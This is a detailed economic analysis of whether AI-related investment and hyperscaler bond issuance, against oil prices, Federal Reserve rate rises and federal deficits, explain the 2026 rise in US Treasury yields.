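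Faster growth also raises the yield, while lower inflation reduces it. Breakeven inflation was about 2.4% at the start of October and the Federal Reserve aims for 2%, so AI probably can't lower long-run expected inflation by much more than 0.4 points. If AI lowered it by that much and raised expected growth by half a point, the simple formula would add 0.75 points to the real yield, and the nominal yield would rise by 0.35 points. The hopeful forecast is more plausible if AI raises productivity to a new level and growth then returns to normal, because the real rate could then fall back too.

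### PIMCO's September note

This view is easy to confuse with the view that AI bonds displace Treasuries. Tony Rodriguez of Nuveen, quoted by Axios, used "crowding out" for a general demand for capital, which could raise rates even if no investor swapped a Treasury for a hyperscaler's bond. Many projects also have both effects. If Oracle sells 30-year bonds to build a data center, it competes for workers and chips, and it leaves investors with more of the interest-rate risk that De Vere and colleagues studied. A data center paid for out of profits has only the first effect, while selling 30-year bonds to buy back shares has mainly the second.

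Lotfi Karoui, a credit strategist at PIMCO, wrote in September that AI capital spending may well be lifting the equilibrium real rate through saving and investment, but that the data offer little support for the narrower claim that AI bonds are directly crowding out Treasuries. The Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 summarized this argument in *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应*. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, a note based on data to late May, Karoui accepted that debt-funded AI spending might eventually raise the compensation investors want for risk, but expected this to take years.

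Karoui's test examines bond sales that surprised investors. If everyone expects Meta to sell $25 billion of bonds on Tuesday, prices will already have adjusted, so a quiet Treasury market that day is not informative. Karoui identified six deals over the previous year in which the borrower's existing bonds fell unusually far around the announcement, a sign that investors had not fully anticipated the size or the timing. Treasury yields, the term premium and the gap between swap rates and Treasury yields gave very little indication that these surprises raised the government's borrowing costs.

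Six deals are too few to rule out an effect of a few basis points, since the 10-year yield often moves that much in a day for other reasons. The result is also not evidence for the saving-and-investment explanation, which Karoui offers only as a possibility. That explanation is somewhat at odds with PIMCO's argument in a July note that AI seemed to be lowering the neutral rate.

### Yields around AI model releases

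The July note drew on a direct test of the growth argument. If investors think better AI will make people much richer, long-term real yields should rise when a company releases an unexpectedly good model. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell (*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, 2025, revised July 2026).

They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked Treasury yields for 15 or 30 trading days before and after each date, and used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together. Yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which may reflect leaks, because outside testers had early access to some of the models.

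Thirty dates is a small sample, so the main danger is coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and checked how often these produced equally large moves. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield series backward and forward in time. They also divided the releases by how predictions changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters expected general artificial intelligence sooner around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

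The table gives their p-values for the 10-year Treasury yield. A p-value is the probability of a move at least as large as the one observed if releases had no connection with yields, so a low p-value makes coincidence less likely.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted yields, 15 days each side | Shifted yields, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
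| All 30 | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 17 where forecasters expected AI sooner | under 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 13 where forecasters expected AI later | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Yields clearly fell in the shorter window, mostly around releases that looked like good news about AI. The evidence is weaker for the longer window, in which more unrelated news arrives. One pair of models came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but removing any single date left the results similar. The releases that looked like good news also stood out at long maturities when Andrews and Farboodi compared them with the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

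The result depends heavily on which models are included, though. The four companies' leading models were all closed, meaning customers could use them but not download them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the typical closed release and rose by roughly 10 around the typical open one, and the effect across all 47 was about zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved forecasts of general AI earlier and those that moved them later, which conflicts with the split in the table.

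Björkegren offers several possible reasons for the contrast, one of which fits the investment view. Any company can build its own systems on an open model, so an open release might lead more companies to borrow and invest. But open and closed models may also, by chance, have come out under different market conditions. Without some such reason, investors are unlikely to have expected opposite effects from such similar technology, so the fall around closed models is weak evidence about AI in general.

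PIMCO's own calculation is simpler. It uses the five-year real rate that investors can lock in for a period starting five years from now. PIMCO added up the changes in this forward rate on 43 days since January 2023 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model. If the five-year real yield is 2.5% and the 10-year one is 2.9%, the forward rate is about 3.3%, because the two halves of the decade have to average 2.9%. PIMCO uses it as a stand-in for the neutral rate because the effects of the current business cycle should have faded within five years.

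On the 43 release days, the forward rate fell by about 100 basis points in total. Over the whole period it rose by about 100, so it must have risen by about 200 on the other days. If the rate normally moves five or six basis points a day, 43 random days would typically add up to a move of 30 to 40 in either direction, so a fall of 100 is unlikely to be chance. But single-day changes miss the leaks that Andrews and Farboodi allowed for, and PIMCO's list included hardly any of the open models around whose releases Björkegren saw yields rise.

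### What a fall in yields could mean

In the growth formula, lower yields mean lower expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with γ at 2, the average release reduced expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If those effects lasted, 30 releases would have reduced it by almost 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that investors lowered their growth expectations that much while paying record prices for technology shares.

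Alternatively, the releases may have made extreme outcomes seem less likely. People who expect AI to cause human extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters, have little reason to save, so those fears and hopes raise interest rates. A fall of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of such an outcome would explain the average move equally well. But it seems odd that better models would make investors think extreme outcomes less likely.

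PIMCO's preferred explanation is that workers who fear losing their jobs save more and want safe assets. In November it added that the AI boom was making the US economy more vulnerable to shocks, which strengthened the case for owning Treasuries, according to the 财联社 newswire item *Pimco称AI带来的颠覆性风险提升债券吸引力* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty played very little part, but their calculation covers uncertainty about total consumption, so it doesn't rule out an effect from workers' fear of losing their jobs.

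Investors may also think that AI will improve the government's finances. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron doubt that the falls in yields around releases have to mean lower expected growth. As PIMCO summarizes their reasoning, tax revenue rises much more with productivity than government spending does, so Treasuries are safer when AI does well. This would reduce the term premium, and PIMCO estimates that a lower term premium explains about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases. Only the other half would then reflect lower expected short-term rates, so the neutral rate that investors expect may have fallen much less than 100 basis points. The price of five-year insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's sample, which gives this explanation little support, although five-year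 insurance may not capture worries about the distant future.

Lower expected inflation can explain only part of the fall in Treasury yields around releases. Prices of ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries suggest that long-run expected inflation fell somewhat, but the yields on the protected bonds, which are real yields, fell too.

Under several of these explanations, investors can expect faster growth and still accept a lower yield, so the release studies don't show that investors are pessimistic about AI. But the studies do make it harder to argue that optimism about AI alone raises Treasury yields, which is how ING explains most of the part of the rise that it attributes to AI.

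### Why short windows can miss a slow boom

Investors learn what AI can do from a model release, but they learn much less from it about how many data centers companies will build. They learn that over months from earnings reports, construction permits and equipment orders. AI progress could therefore lower yields a little on release days while the spending it encourages raises them slowly the rest of the time.

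If the investment boom added a quarter of a basis point a day to the 10-year yield, or 60 basis points over 240 trading days, it would have added about 11 basis points on PIMCO's 43 release days. That would be hard to detect in a total change of minus 100 basis points. Andrews and Farboodi's random-date test would also miss it, because random dates from the same year would contain the same upward drift. Björkegren's regressions explicitly subtract the trend. All three methods detect sudden reactions well but are poor at detecting gradual pressure. The 200-basis-point rise that PIMCO found on other days is easily large enough to include the boom's effect, but it also includes the effects of everything else that happened on those days.

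Andrews and Farboodi's sample also ends in December 2025, and Björkegren's ends earlier. Neither covers the rise in yields during 2026.

### The record of saving and investment

A slower test uses the national accounts, which record how much each part of the economy saves and invests. A large enough investment boom should turn companies as a group into heavy net borrowers. In August, Brooks (2026) concluded in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* that the US figures point "overwhelmingly" to the budget deficit. Corporate net borrowing was far below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while government borrowing was large by historical standards.

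This is a serious objection to the idea that AI investment explains most of the rise, but the change in companies' net borrowing matters as well as its level. If technology companies used to save $300 billion a year more than they invested and now invest everything they save, other borrowers have lost $300 billion a year of funds, even though the companies' net borrowing is zero. That puts as much pressure on interest rates as an increase in net borrowing from zero to $300 billion a year.

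*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) describes a second test. In early November, AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about tighter permits and regulation for data centers. If expected AI investment had been holding up long-term yields, those yields should have dropped, but Brooks reported that they barely moved. This test bears more directly on the investment view than Karoui's six bond deals do, because the news was about how much companies would be able to build.

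However, it was only one week, and it included the US midterm elections, which could have changed investors' expectations for the deficit. PIMCO described turbulence in technology shares that autumn, possibly the same episode, in which Treasury yields did fall. It attributed the fall to investors looking for safety. Even a clear drop in yields would have been hard to interpret, because it could have come from either fear or lower expected investment.

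## The view that inflation, the Federal Reserve and deficits explain the rise

The 30-year Treasury yield reached 5.34% on 18 August 2026, its highest since 2007. The next day, the Reuters report *US Treasury to double sizes of some debt buyback operations* (Psaledakis, Lawder and Burns, 2026) attributed this to fear that the war with Iran was about to escalate and concern about the government's finances, and did not mention AI. When the 10-year yield passed 5% four weeks later, China Daily's *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) linked it to inflation and to bets on a Federal Reserve rate rise.

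People who hold this view attribute most of the 94-basis-point rise in the yield between the February auction and 24 September to oil, the Federal Reserve and the deficit. They can still accept that hyperscaler bonds compete with Treasuries.

### Oil and inflation

The war began at the end of February, a little over two weeks after that auction. Higher oil prices then fueled a jump in inflation, which eased slightly in July, according to 6abc's *Fed's Warsh* (2026). Warsh said at Jackson Hole in late August that the Federal Reserve's preferred price index had risen 3.7% in a year, and at an annual rate of 4.1% over the latest six months.

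Oil was only part of the problem, because inflation had been above the Federal Reserve's 2% target for 65 months, since long before the war. Over the previous year, 54% of the goods and services in the index had risen in price by more than 3%, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. The energy shock also hadn't fully reached consumers. Das (2026), in *Why public debt is threatening private pockets*, expected that higher costs for fertilizer, chemicals and plastics might take until 2027 to reach final prices, and that tariffs would keep adding to costs.

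Even so, a year or two of high inflation directly adds little to a 10-year yield. In September the median Federal Reserve official expected inflation of 3.7% in 2026 and 2.3% in 2027. If inflation then stayed at the 2% target for eight years, it would average 2.2% over the decade. An investor who wanted full compensation would ask for only about 20 basis points more than if inflation had been on target throughout.

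The yield would rise much further if investors stopped expecting inflation to come back down. If they expected 3% for the whole decade, they would want a full percentage point more. But Warsh said that medium-term inflation expectations looked stable, and PIMCO noted in August that most of the recent rise had been in real yields. Oil may have raised the term premium a little by making inflation harder to predict, but any large effect it had on the 10-year yield probably came through how investors expected the Federal Reserve to respond.

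### The Federal Reserve's turn toward higher rates

At the start of September, the Federal Reserve's short-term rate target was 3.5–3.75%, and President Trump wanted it lower. Warsh had become chair in May. At the July meeting, all officials agreed that inflation was too high, but what Warsh later called "a good majority" preferred to wait for more information. A minority apparently wanted to act right away.

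On 28 August, at the central bankers' annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Warsh said that waiting any longer to raise rates would require officials to be confident that underlying inflation was moving toward 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed". He had said he wouldn't give forward guidance, meaning hints about future decisions, but analysts at ING thought his words "smacked of forward guidance". The odds of a September rate increase jumped, according to Semafor's *Fed chair Warsh's Jackson Hole speech eases investor fears* (2026). Bond yields also surged, according to OMFIF's *Jackson Hole 2026* (2026), and Yardeni Research says in an analysis on the data site MacroMicro that the speech raised interest rates at all maturities.

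The Federal Reserve voted unanimously on 16 September to raise its target rate to 3.75–4%. The Associated Press' *Federal Reserve hikes key rate for 1st time in 3 years* (2026) reported that this was the first increase since 2023. Revell (2026), in *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*, blamed high energy prices for part of the inflation behind the increase. The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates in search of 'timelier' drop in inflation* (2026) reported that officials also signaled further increases. Warsh said that day that their median projection was for a rate of 4.1% at the end of both 2026 and 2027, or about one more quarter-point rise.

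The timing of the rise in the 10-year yield fits the Federal Reserve explanation well. In August PIMCO wrote that the yield was still between 3.75% and 4.75%, its reference range for several years. The yield was about 4.65% on 19 August. By 14 September, after the speech and two days before the decision, it had reached 5.01%. But oil prices also rose again in those weeks, and technology companies were selling record amounts of bonds, so the dates alone don't identify the Federal Reserve as the cause.

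How much a rate rise adds to the 10-year yield depends on how long investors expect it to last. A rise from about 3.6% to 4.1% is half a percentage point. If investors expect it to last two years before the rate returns to its old path, the average rate over ten years goes up by 0.1 points. If they expect it to last the whole decade, the yield rises by half a point, a little over half of the 94 basis points.

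Changed expectations about the Federal Reserve could explain nearly all of the rise if investors in February were expecting rate cuts. If they expected short-term rates to average 3.2% over the decade then and 4.1% now, the change would add 90 basis points to the 10-year yield. But an oil shock that fades in a year or two is not a good reason to expect higher rates in 2034. Attributing most of the rise to the Federal Reserve therefore also requires a lasting reason for it to keep rates up, such as large deficits, stubborn inflation or strong investment.

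A rate rise can also reduce long-term yields if investors had feared that the central bank would tolerate high inflation. Some investors did fear this, and the Jackson Hole speech reassured them. Yields rose anyway, so the prospect of higher short-term rates seems to have outweighed the relief.

### The deficit

The government's total debt passed $40 trillion in August. That includes money the government owes itself, for example to the Social Security trust funds. American Action Forum (2026), a Washington think tank, gives $32.0 trillion, which is probably the part held outside the government. The smaller number is more relevant to yields because the Treasury has to find investors willing to hold that debt.

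*U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026) reported that the government collected $5.4 trillion and spent $7.4 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, including more than $1 trillion on net interest. The Treasury put the deficit at $1.992 trillion, up from $1.775 trillion a year earlier. Only the 2020 and 2021 deficits were larger, according to *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026* (Harring, 2026). The government was paying for pandemic relief in those years, but in 2026 unemployment was about 4.1%, and a strong economy normally shrinks the deficit.

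Tariff refunds were one reason the federal deficit grew in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). On 10 August the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for Congress, raised its deficit estimate for the year from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion as tariff revenue fell, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. The sell-off in long bonds came eight days later.

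The table adds the 11-month estimate from *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) and the October estimate from *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026).

| Period | Deficit | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $432 billion | +$141 billion | American Action Forum |
| October 2025 to July 2026 | $1.8 trillion | +$170 billion | American Action Forum |
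| October 2025 to August 2026 | $2.0 trillion | −$6 billion, or +$82 billion without calendar effects | The Fiscal Times |
| Full fiscal year 2026 | $1.992 trillion | +$217 billion | Harring |
| October 2026 | $409 billion | +$125 billion | Pringle |

The 11-month figure understates how much the deficit worsened because of the timing of Labor Day. In 2025 the holiday fell on 1 September, so payments due that day went out in August and raised the earlier year's 11-month total. Adjusted for such timing shifts, the cumulative deficit was $82 billion larger than a year before at the end of August and $217 billion larger at the end of September. Most of the increase therefore came in September, when yields also rose fastest.

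Deficits raise the 10-year yield mainly through the term premium, as hyperscaler bonds would. Deficits can also raise expected short-term rates, because government spending adds to demand and gives the Federal Reserve a reason to keep its rate high.

But investors already knew in February, when the 10-year note sold at a yield of 4.177%, that the government was borrowing almost $1.8 trillion a year. The $217 billion increase is only about two-thirds of a percent of annual US output. Deficits could explain most of the rise only if they changed what investors expected in the years ahead, and some news could have done that. Besides the lost tariff revenue, Das mentions a proposed "Trump dividend" of $5,000 for every adult if the Republicans kept control of Congress, which would cost about $1 trillion.

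Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution used the national accounts to argue that the deficit was to blame, and he also pointed to how yields responded to economic data. Yields usually fall when data are weaker than expected, because investors then expect lower short-term rates. Over the month to early September, most data disappointed, yet yields rose. Brooks concluded that demand for Treasuries was weaker than it looked and that investors were worrying about the deficit (reported in Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt is even worse than it seems*).

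The argument works by elimination, so it depends on what else could have raised yields that month. Oil prices were climbing again as the fighting intensified, and heavy corporate bond issuance would have produced the same pattern. Ed Yardeni, the strategist who wrote of "reverse crowding out", didn't think investors were revolting over the debt. He thought yields were returning to where they had been before the 2008 financial crisis and expected the 10-year to stay between 4% and 5%. It touched 5% about a week later, which doesn't refute him but suggests that something beyond a return to normal helped raise yields.

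### Weaker demand from foreign governments

The increase in debt matters more because the traditional buyers are no longer buying as before. Foreign central banks used to buy large amounts of Treasuries as a safe place for their reserves and cared little about the yield. Many now prefer gold. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund, has proposed moving some of its bond holdings out of Treasuries. The Gulf states have less to invest because of the war and may have to sell some of their holdings.

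Das puts Japan's share of the Treasury market at 4%, down from 18% in 2004. The share fell because Japan added to its reserves more slowly than the US government added to its debt. The market is several times larger than it was in 2004, so Japan's share would have fallen steeply even if it had never sold a bond.

Over 22 years, hedge funds have taken over part of the role of foreign governments in buying Treasuries. That shift was too slow to explain a seven-month jump in the yield, but it could have made the jump bigger, because hedge funds buy only when the price is attractive. A central bank that wants $10 billion of Treasuries for its reserves may buy them at 4.5% or at 5%, while a hedge fund may need the higher yield before it buys any. When hedge funds make up more of the buyers, the same deficit, oil shock or hyperscaler bond sale moves the yield further.

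### The August buybacks

On 19 August, the day after the 30-year yield reached 5.34%, the Treasury said it would buy back more long-dated bonds. It had held regular buybacks for several years. In a buyback, the Treasury names a group of older bonds, investors offer to sell them at prices they choose, and the Treasury accepts the offers it finds cheapest, up to a limit. It pays with money from selling new debt, so a buyback does not lastingly reduce what the government owes.

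Buybacks are meant to keep the market for older bonds working. Investors trade older bonds much less than the newest ones, so a holder who needs to sell an old bond quickly may have to accept a poor price. A regular buyer reduces that risk. On 18 August the Treasury bought $2 billion of bonds maturing in 2048 and 2051, out of nearly $20 billion that investors offered. It paid 52 cents on the dollar for one of them, issued in 2021 when interest rates were very low, according to The Vault Report's *Why Treasury Doubled Its Long-Term Bond Buybacks*.

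The Treasury raised its limit on buybacks of bonds with 10 to 30 years left from $2 billion to at least $4 billion per operation, effective between 9 September and 4 November. The 10-year yield fell 6 basis points on the news and the 30-year yield fell 9, according to *Treasury doubles debt buybacks as Bessent moves to steady bond market* (Cox, CNBC, 2026).

The direct effect on supply was tiny. If the Treasury buys an additional $2 billion of long bonds with money raised by selling short-term bills, it removes at most about $4 billion of ten-year equivalents from the market. Ten such operations would remove about $40 billion, while the Dallas Fed paper implies that the Treasury supplies roughly $2.9 trillion a year. The economist Mohamed El-Erian called the purchases small compared with net issuance and saw them as a step toward "yield curve control", in which officials try to hold long-term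 yields down. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI wrote that the purchases changed "almost nothing in terms of the fundamentals", which he said included both government deficits and a "tidal wave" of hyperscaler debt.

The announcement may have mattered more as a surprise. The Treasury had published its buyback schedule for the quarter just two weeks earlier (National Mortgage News, *Bessent deploys debt buybacks in sign of concern over yield rise*, 2026). Guha thought the surprise would help for a while, because investors betting on lower bond prices would fear being "ambushed again". But potential bond buyers also rely on the schedule, and changing it after a bad day adds to their uncertainty.

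Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, worried that the Treasury was working against the Federal Reserve. Lower long-term yields encourage people to borrow and spend, which makes inflation harder to bring down, so the Federal Reserve might have to raise short-term rates further. He also accused Bessent of acting with the coming election in mind. *US bond markets on edge despite bond buyback expansion* (Rao, 2026) reported that the pledge did little to calm the market. By mid-September Bessent was defending it in congressional hearings that *US 10-year yield hits highest level since 2007* (Ruberry, 2026) called contentious.

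None of this shows that the buybacks raised yields. The 10-year yield rose by about 36 basis points between the announcement and 14 September, but the Jackson Hole speech and the renewed fighting are much more likely causes.

### Yields in other rich countries

According to Das, 10-year yields in the US, Japan, the UK, Europe and Australia all rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points between the start of 2026 and 21 September. In August, German 30-year yields were at their highest since 2011, French 30-year yields at their highest since the 2008 financial crisis, and Japanese 10-year yields at their highest in three decades.

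American tariff refunds, Treasury buybacks and Trump's quarrel with the Federal Reserve are poor explanations for a rise in Japanese yields. If at least 0.6 percentage points of the increase was common to all these countries, only about 0.3 points remain for causes specific to the United States. That estimate is probably too low, because US causes can also raise yields elsewhere. An investor who can get 5% from the US Treasury will ask for more from Germany too.

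The comparison with other countries fits the deficit explanation if the problem is deficits across rich countries, not just in the US. The average deficit across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 4.6% of output, against about 6% in the US. Oil fits easily, since every country pays more when the world price rises. Warsh said on 16 September that most advanced economies were facing price pressures. But worldwide demand for capital would also raise yields everywhere, and the AI boom is part of that demand. The comparison therefore weakens explanations that blame only American politics, but doesn't help much in choosing between oil and AI.

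### Why AI is hard to separate from the other causes

The best reply to this view is that AI spending helped make the economy run hot. In his Jackson Hole speech, Warsh said that investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown by about 9% in a year, the fastest since 2021. He thought AI probably accounted for more than half of this year's growth in business capital spending.

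If the hyperscalers had built less, demand would have been weaker and the Federal Reserve might have waited longer to raise rates. An analyst who attributes the whole September increase in the yield to the Fed may therefore be including some of AI's effect. AI has also raised some prices directly. Das reports that the boom has made processors and memory chips more expensive, in some cases six times as expensive, which raises the price of electronics.

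The reply is most persuasive about the later years of the bond's ten-year term. A war in the Middle East is a good reason to expect higher short-term rates in 2027 but a poor one for 2034. A long investment boom could keep rates up for years, but deficits could too, so it doesn't follow that AI was the missing cause.

AI probably didn't cause most of the inflation. Prices were already rising too fast in 2021, before the data center boom, and in 2026 they rose across more than half of what households buy, while electronics are a small part of household spending. The reply also supports blaming AI spending more than AI borrowing. Borrowing adds to inflation only if it lets companies build more than they could otherwise afford. By September it probably did, since their cash reserves alone were no longer enough.

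## How large AI borrowing is beside Treasury borrowing

AMRO counted about $160 billion of hyperscaler bonds in the first nine months of 2026, while press reports put technology companies' borrowing over the same period at around $500 billion. The figures can both be right because they cover different companies and different kinds of debt. Much of the debt in the larger figure has little to do with the market for Treasury notes.

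### What the published totals cover

The $160 billion reported by Newsroom America covers only dollar bonds sold by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Aviva Investors (2026) put hyperscaler bond sales in all currencies at roughly $170 billion by 26 June, with more than a third in currencies other than the dollar. By then, Amazon had sold $37 billion of dollar bonds, as well as bonds for €14.5 billion, 14 billion Canadian dollars and 2.8 billion Swiss francs. Alphabet had borrowed in six currencies, and Microsoft had sold no bonds.

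The early September figure of $223 billion comes from Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, according to Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*. It almost certainly includes the foreign bonds, since it is well above AMRO's dollar total for a slightly longer period. Wood compared it with $108 billion in all of 2025. Data from the financial firm LSEG in Reuters's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* also show $108 billion for 2025, and almost $220 billion for 2026 by the time of the article.

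Another common figure for 2025 is BofA Securities' $121 billion, which covers US corporate bonds sold by five hyperscalers. Those sales averaged $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, Roytburg reports. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, says hyperscalers' gross bond sales topped $100 billion, which is consistent with either 2025 figure. On Wood's numbers, bond sales had already doubled by early September. Comparing his $223 billion with BofA's $121 billion gives a smaller increase, but it doesn't mean much because the figures come from different series.

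The $500 billion figure carried by The Straits Times covers a far wider group of borrowers. It probably comes from a Goldman Sachs estimate or a similar one. Goldman estimated $489 billion of "AI-related supply" by August, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025, according to Pound Sterling Live. Morgan Stanley counted nearly $236 billion of AI-related debt worldwide by the end of May and expected almost $570 billion for the year, according to Zawya. Totals like these can include chipmakers, data center specialists with weak credit ratings, and companies such as Nvidia and SpaceX, which had each raised $25 billion that Aviva left out. They may also include floating-rate loans, which carry almost no interest-rate risk.

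| Total | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $108 billion | 2025 | Hyperscaler bonds | Jefferies, in Free Press Journal |
| $121 billion | 2025 | US corporate bonds of five hyperscalers | BofA, in Roytburg |
| $160 billion | January to September 2026 | Dollar bonds of five hyperscalers | AMRO, in Newsroom America |
| $170 billion | To 26 June 2026 | Hyperscaler bonds in six currencies | Aviva Investors |
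| $223 billion | To early September 2026 | Hyperscaler bonds, probably in all currencies | Jefferies, in Free Press Journal |
| $236 billion | To 31 May 2026 | AI-related debt worldwide | Morgan Stanley, in Zawya |
| $489 billion | To August 2026 | AI-related debt in many markets | Goldman Sachs, in Pound Sterling Live |
| About $500 billion | January to September 2026 | Technology sector borrowing | The Straits Times |

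Estimates of AI's share of the corporate bond market vary for the same reason. According to BNY, the hyperscalers account for just over 12% of more than $1.5 trillion in investment-grade sales. The share is about 19% when all technology and AI borrowers are included, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers*. Chris Della Fave of the advisory firm Post Oak Group estimated 25%, up from 4% two years earlier.

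AMRO's total is the most useful for judging competition with Treasuries, because an investor choosing between a dollar corporate bond and a Treasury isn't much affected by Alphabet's yen bonds. But it leaves out the other AI companies and the swaps that De Vere and colleagues described.

### Gross sales and net sales

Companies sell many bonds just to repay old ones. TwentyFour reports that BofA expected US investment-grade bond sales of $2.1 trillion in 2026, but only $750 billion after subtracting repayments. Nearly two-thirds of the money raised would therefore go back to bondholders.

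The hyperscalers, unusually, have few old bonds to repay. A PIMCO commentary on Advisor Perspectives (2026) put their net supply by early August at $120 billion in the main index of dollar corporate bonds and €22 billion in the euro index. At that pace they would add about $200 billion of dollar bonds over the year, more than a quarter of the net total for all investment-grade companies. Their share of gross sales is half that, so gross sales alone understate how much they are adding to the corporate bond market.

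AI borrowing still looks small beside the government's deficit of nearly $2 trillion, which is about ten times as large. That is also why the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate one, as FT Alphaville found in its analysis of 24 September. Even with record sales, all investment-grade companies together were adding well under half as much debt as the Treasury.

Net sales are a poor measure of interest-rate risk, though. If a company repays a 30-year bond that it sold in 1996 and sells a new 30-year bond of the same size, its net sales are zero. But investors have taken on a lot of risk, because the old bond had almost no duration in its last months and the new one has a duration of about 15. Gross sales include this added risk, but they leave out the risk that disappears as the bonds investors already hold get closer to repayment. The Treasury has by far the larger stock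 of old bonds, so a gross comparison probably exaggerates its contribution more than the hyperscalers'.

### Face value and ten-year equivalents

AMRO's figure of $160 billion is about a fifth of the $800 billion that the Treasury raised from 10-, 20- and 30-year securities in the same nine months. The hyperscalers' bonds had an average maturity of 16.5 years. The average for the Treasury's securities was 17 or 18 years if about half of the $800 billion was in 10-year notes, as its recent sales suggest. With maturities that close, converting both amounts to ten-year equivalents would leave the ratio at roughly a fifth.

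However, the comparison leaves out the Treasury's shorter notes, which together carry a lot of interest-rate risk. Counting every maturity, De Vere and colleagues estimated that AI borrowing would equal an eighth of the Treasury's in 2026, and Ramaswamy later raised this to about 15%, according to BNN Bloomberg. Both estimates include AI companies beyond the five in AMRO's count. If the Treasury's total is still about $2.9 trillion of ten-year equivalents a year, 15% is roughly $435 billion.

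The Japanese bank Nomura produced a higher figure in August. *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that repeats the figure from social media, puts technology companies' borrowing at 25% of the Treasury's bond issuance, five times more than the year before. The estimate probably first appeared in a Bloomberg article of 17 August, the same day National Mortgage News published *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026). "Bonds" is ambiguous, because the Treasury uses the word only for its 20- and 30-year securities, while most people use it for everything longer than a year. If Nomura meant maturities of ten years and up, its 25% is close to AMRO's fifth. The gap between Nomura's 25% and Ramaswamy's 15% doesn't show that AI borrowing jumped by two-thirds over the summer.

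Hyperscalers' share of investment-grade bond sales is largest at the longest maturities. According to Karoui, by 27 May they had sold about $21 billion of 10-year dollar bonds, or 13% of investment-grade sales at that maturity, and about $32 billion of 30-year bonds, or more than 30%. In ten-year equivalents, the 30-year bonds come to about $60 billion, almost three times the 10-year amount. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* reports that hyperscalers owed about 4% of outstanding investment-grade debt but accounted for a third of sales at maturities of 30 years and longer.

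Without the hyperscalers, 30-year bonds made up less than 10% of investment-grade supply, the lowest share in several years. BNY says long-term borrowing had become expensive compared with short-term borrowing, and companies with modest cash needs could wait or borrow for less time. Because these other companies sold fewer long bonds, the total supply of long corporate bonds rose by less than the hyperscalers' sales did.

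Karoui also points out that the average duration of the main US bond indexes was well below its post-pandemic peak, and concludes that the shock to duration supply had not fully arrived. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bond's duration falls when yields rise. A new 30-year bond has a duration of about 21 at a yield of 2.5% and under 15 at 5.5%, so the indexes' duration would have fallen since 2021 even if companies had kept selling the same mix of maturities.

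### The level of supply and its change

By 10 August the hyperscalers had sold $220 billion of debt, $207 billion more than in the same period of 2025, so almost all of it was new supply, according to BNP Paribas data reported by CTV News. Mark's post gives similar figures as annual totals, $12.5 billion for last year and $220 billion for this year, but the $12.5 billion can only cover part of 2025. The total for that year was $108 billion or $121 billion, and most of it came in the autumn.

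FT Alphaville compared the supply of duration so far in 2026 with the same months of 2025 and found that hyperscalers accounted for about half of the change in gross supply, according to a summary by ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS. Hyperscalers can account for that much of the change while being a small part of the market because the Treasury's supply was very large in both years and changed much less than theirs.

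The hyperscalers' share of duration supply can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured against the increase or the total. In an example with invented numbers, the Treasury supplied 80 units of duration last year, the hyperscalers 1 and other companies 19. This year they supply 84, 6 and 20. The hyperscalers account for 5 of the 10 additional units, or half the increase, but only 6 of the 110 units that investors had to buy, or about 5%.

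The change in borrowing is a better starting point than the total for explaining why yields rose, because investors had already priced in the government's usual borrowing. But AI borrowing could account for half of the change in supply without causing half of the rise in yields. Inflation and the Federal Reserve can raise yields even if no one sells an additional bond, and if the total change in supply was small, AI's share of it probably had little effect.

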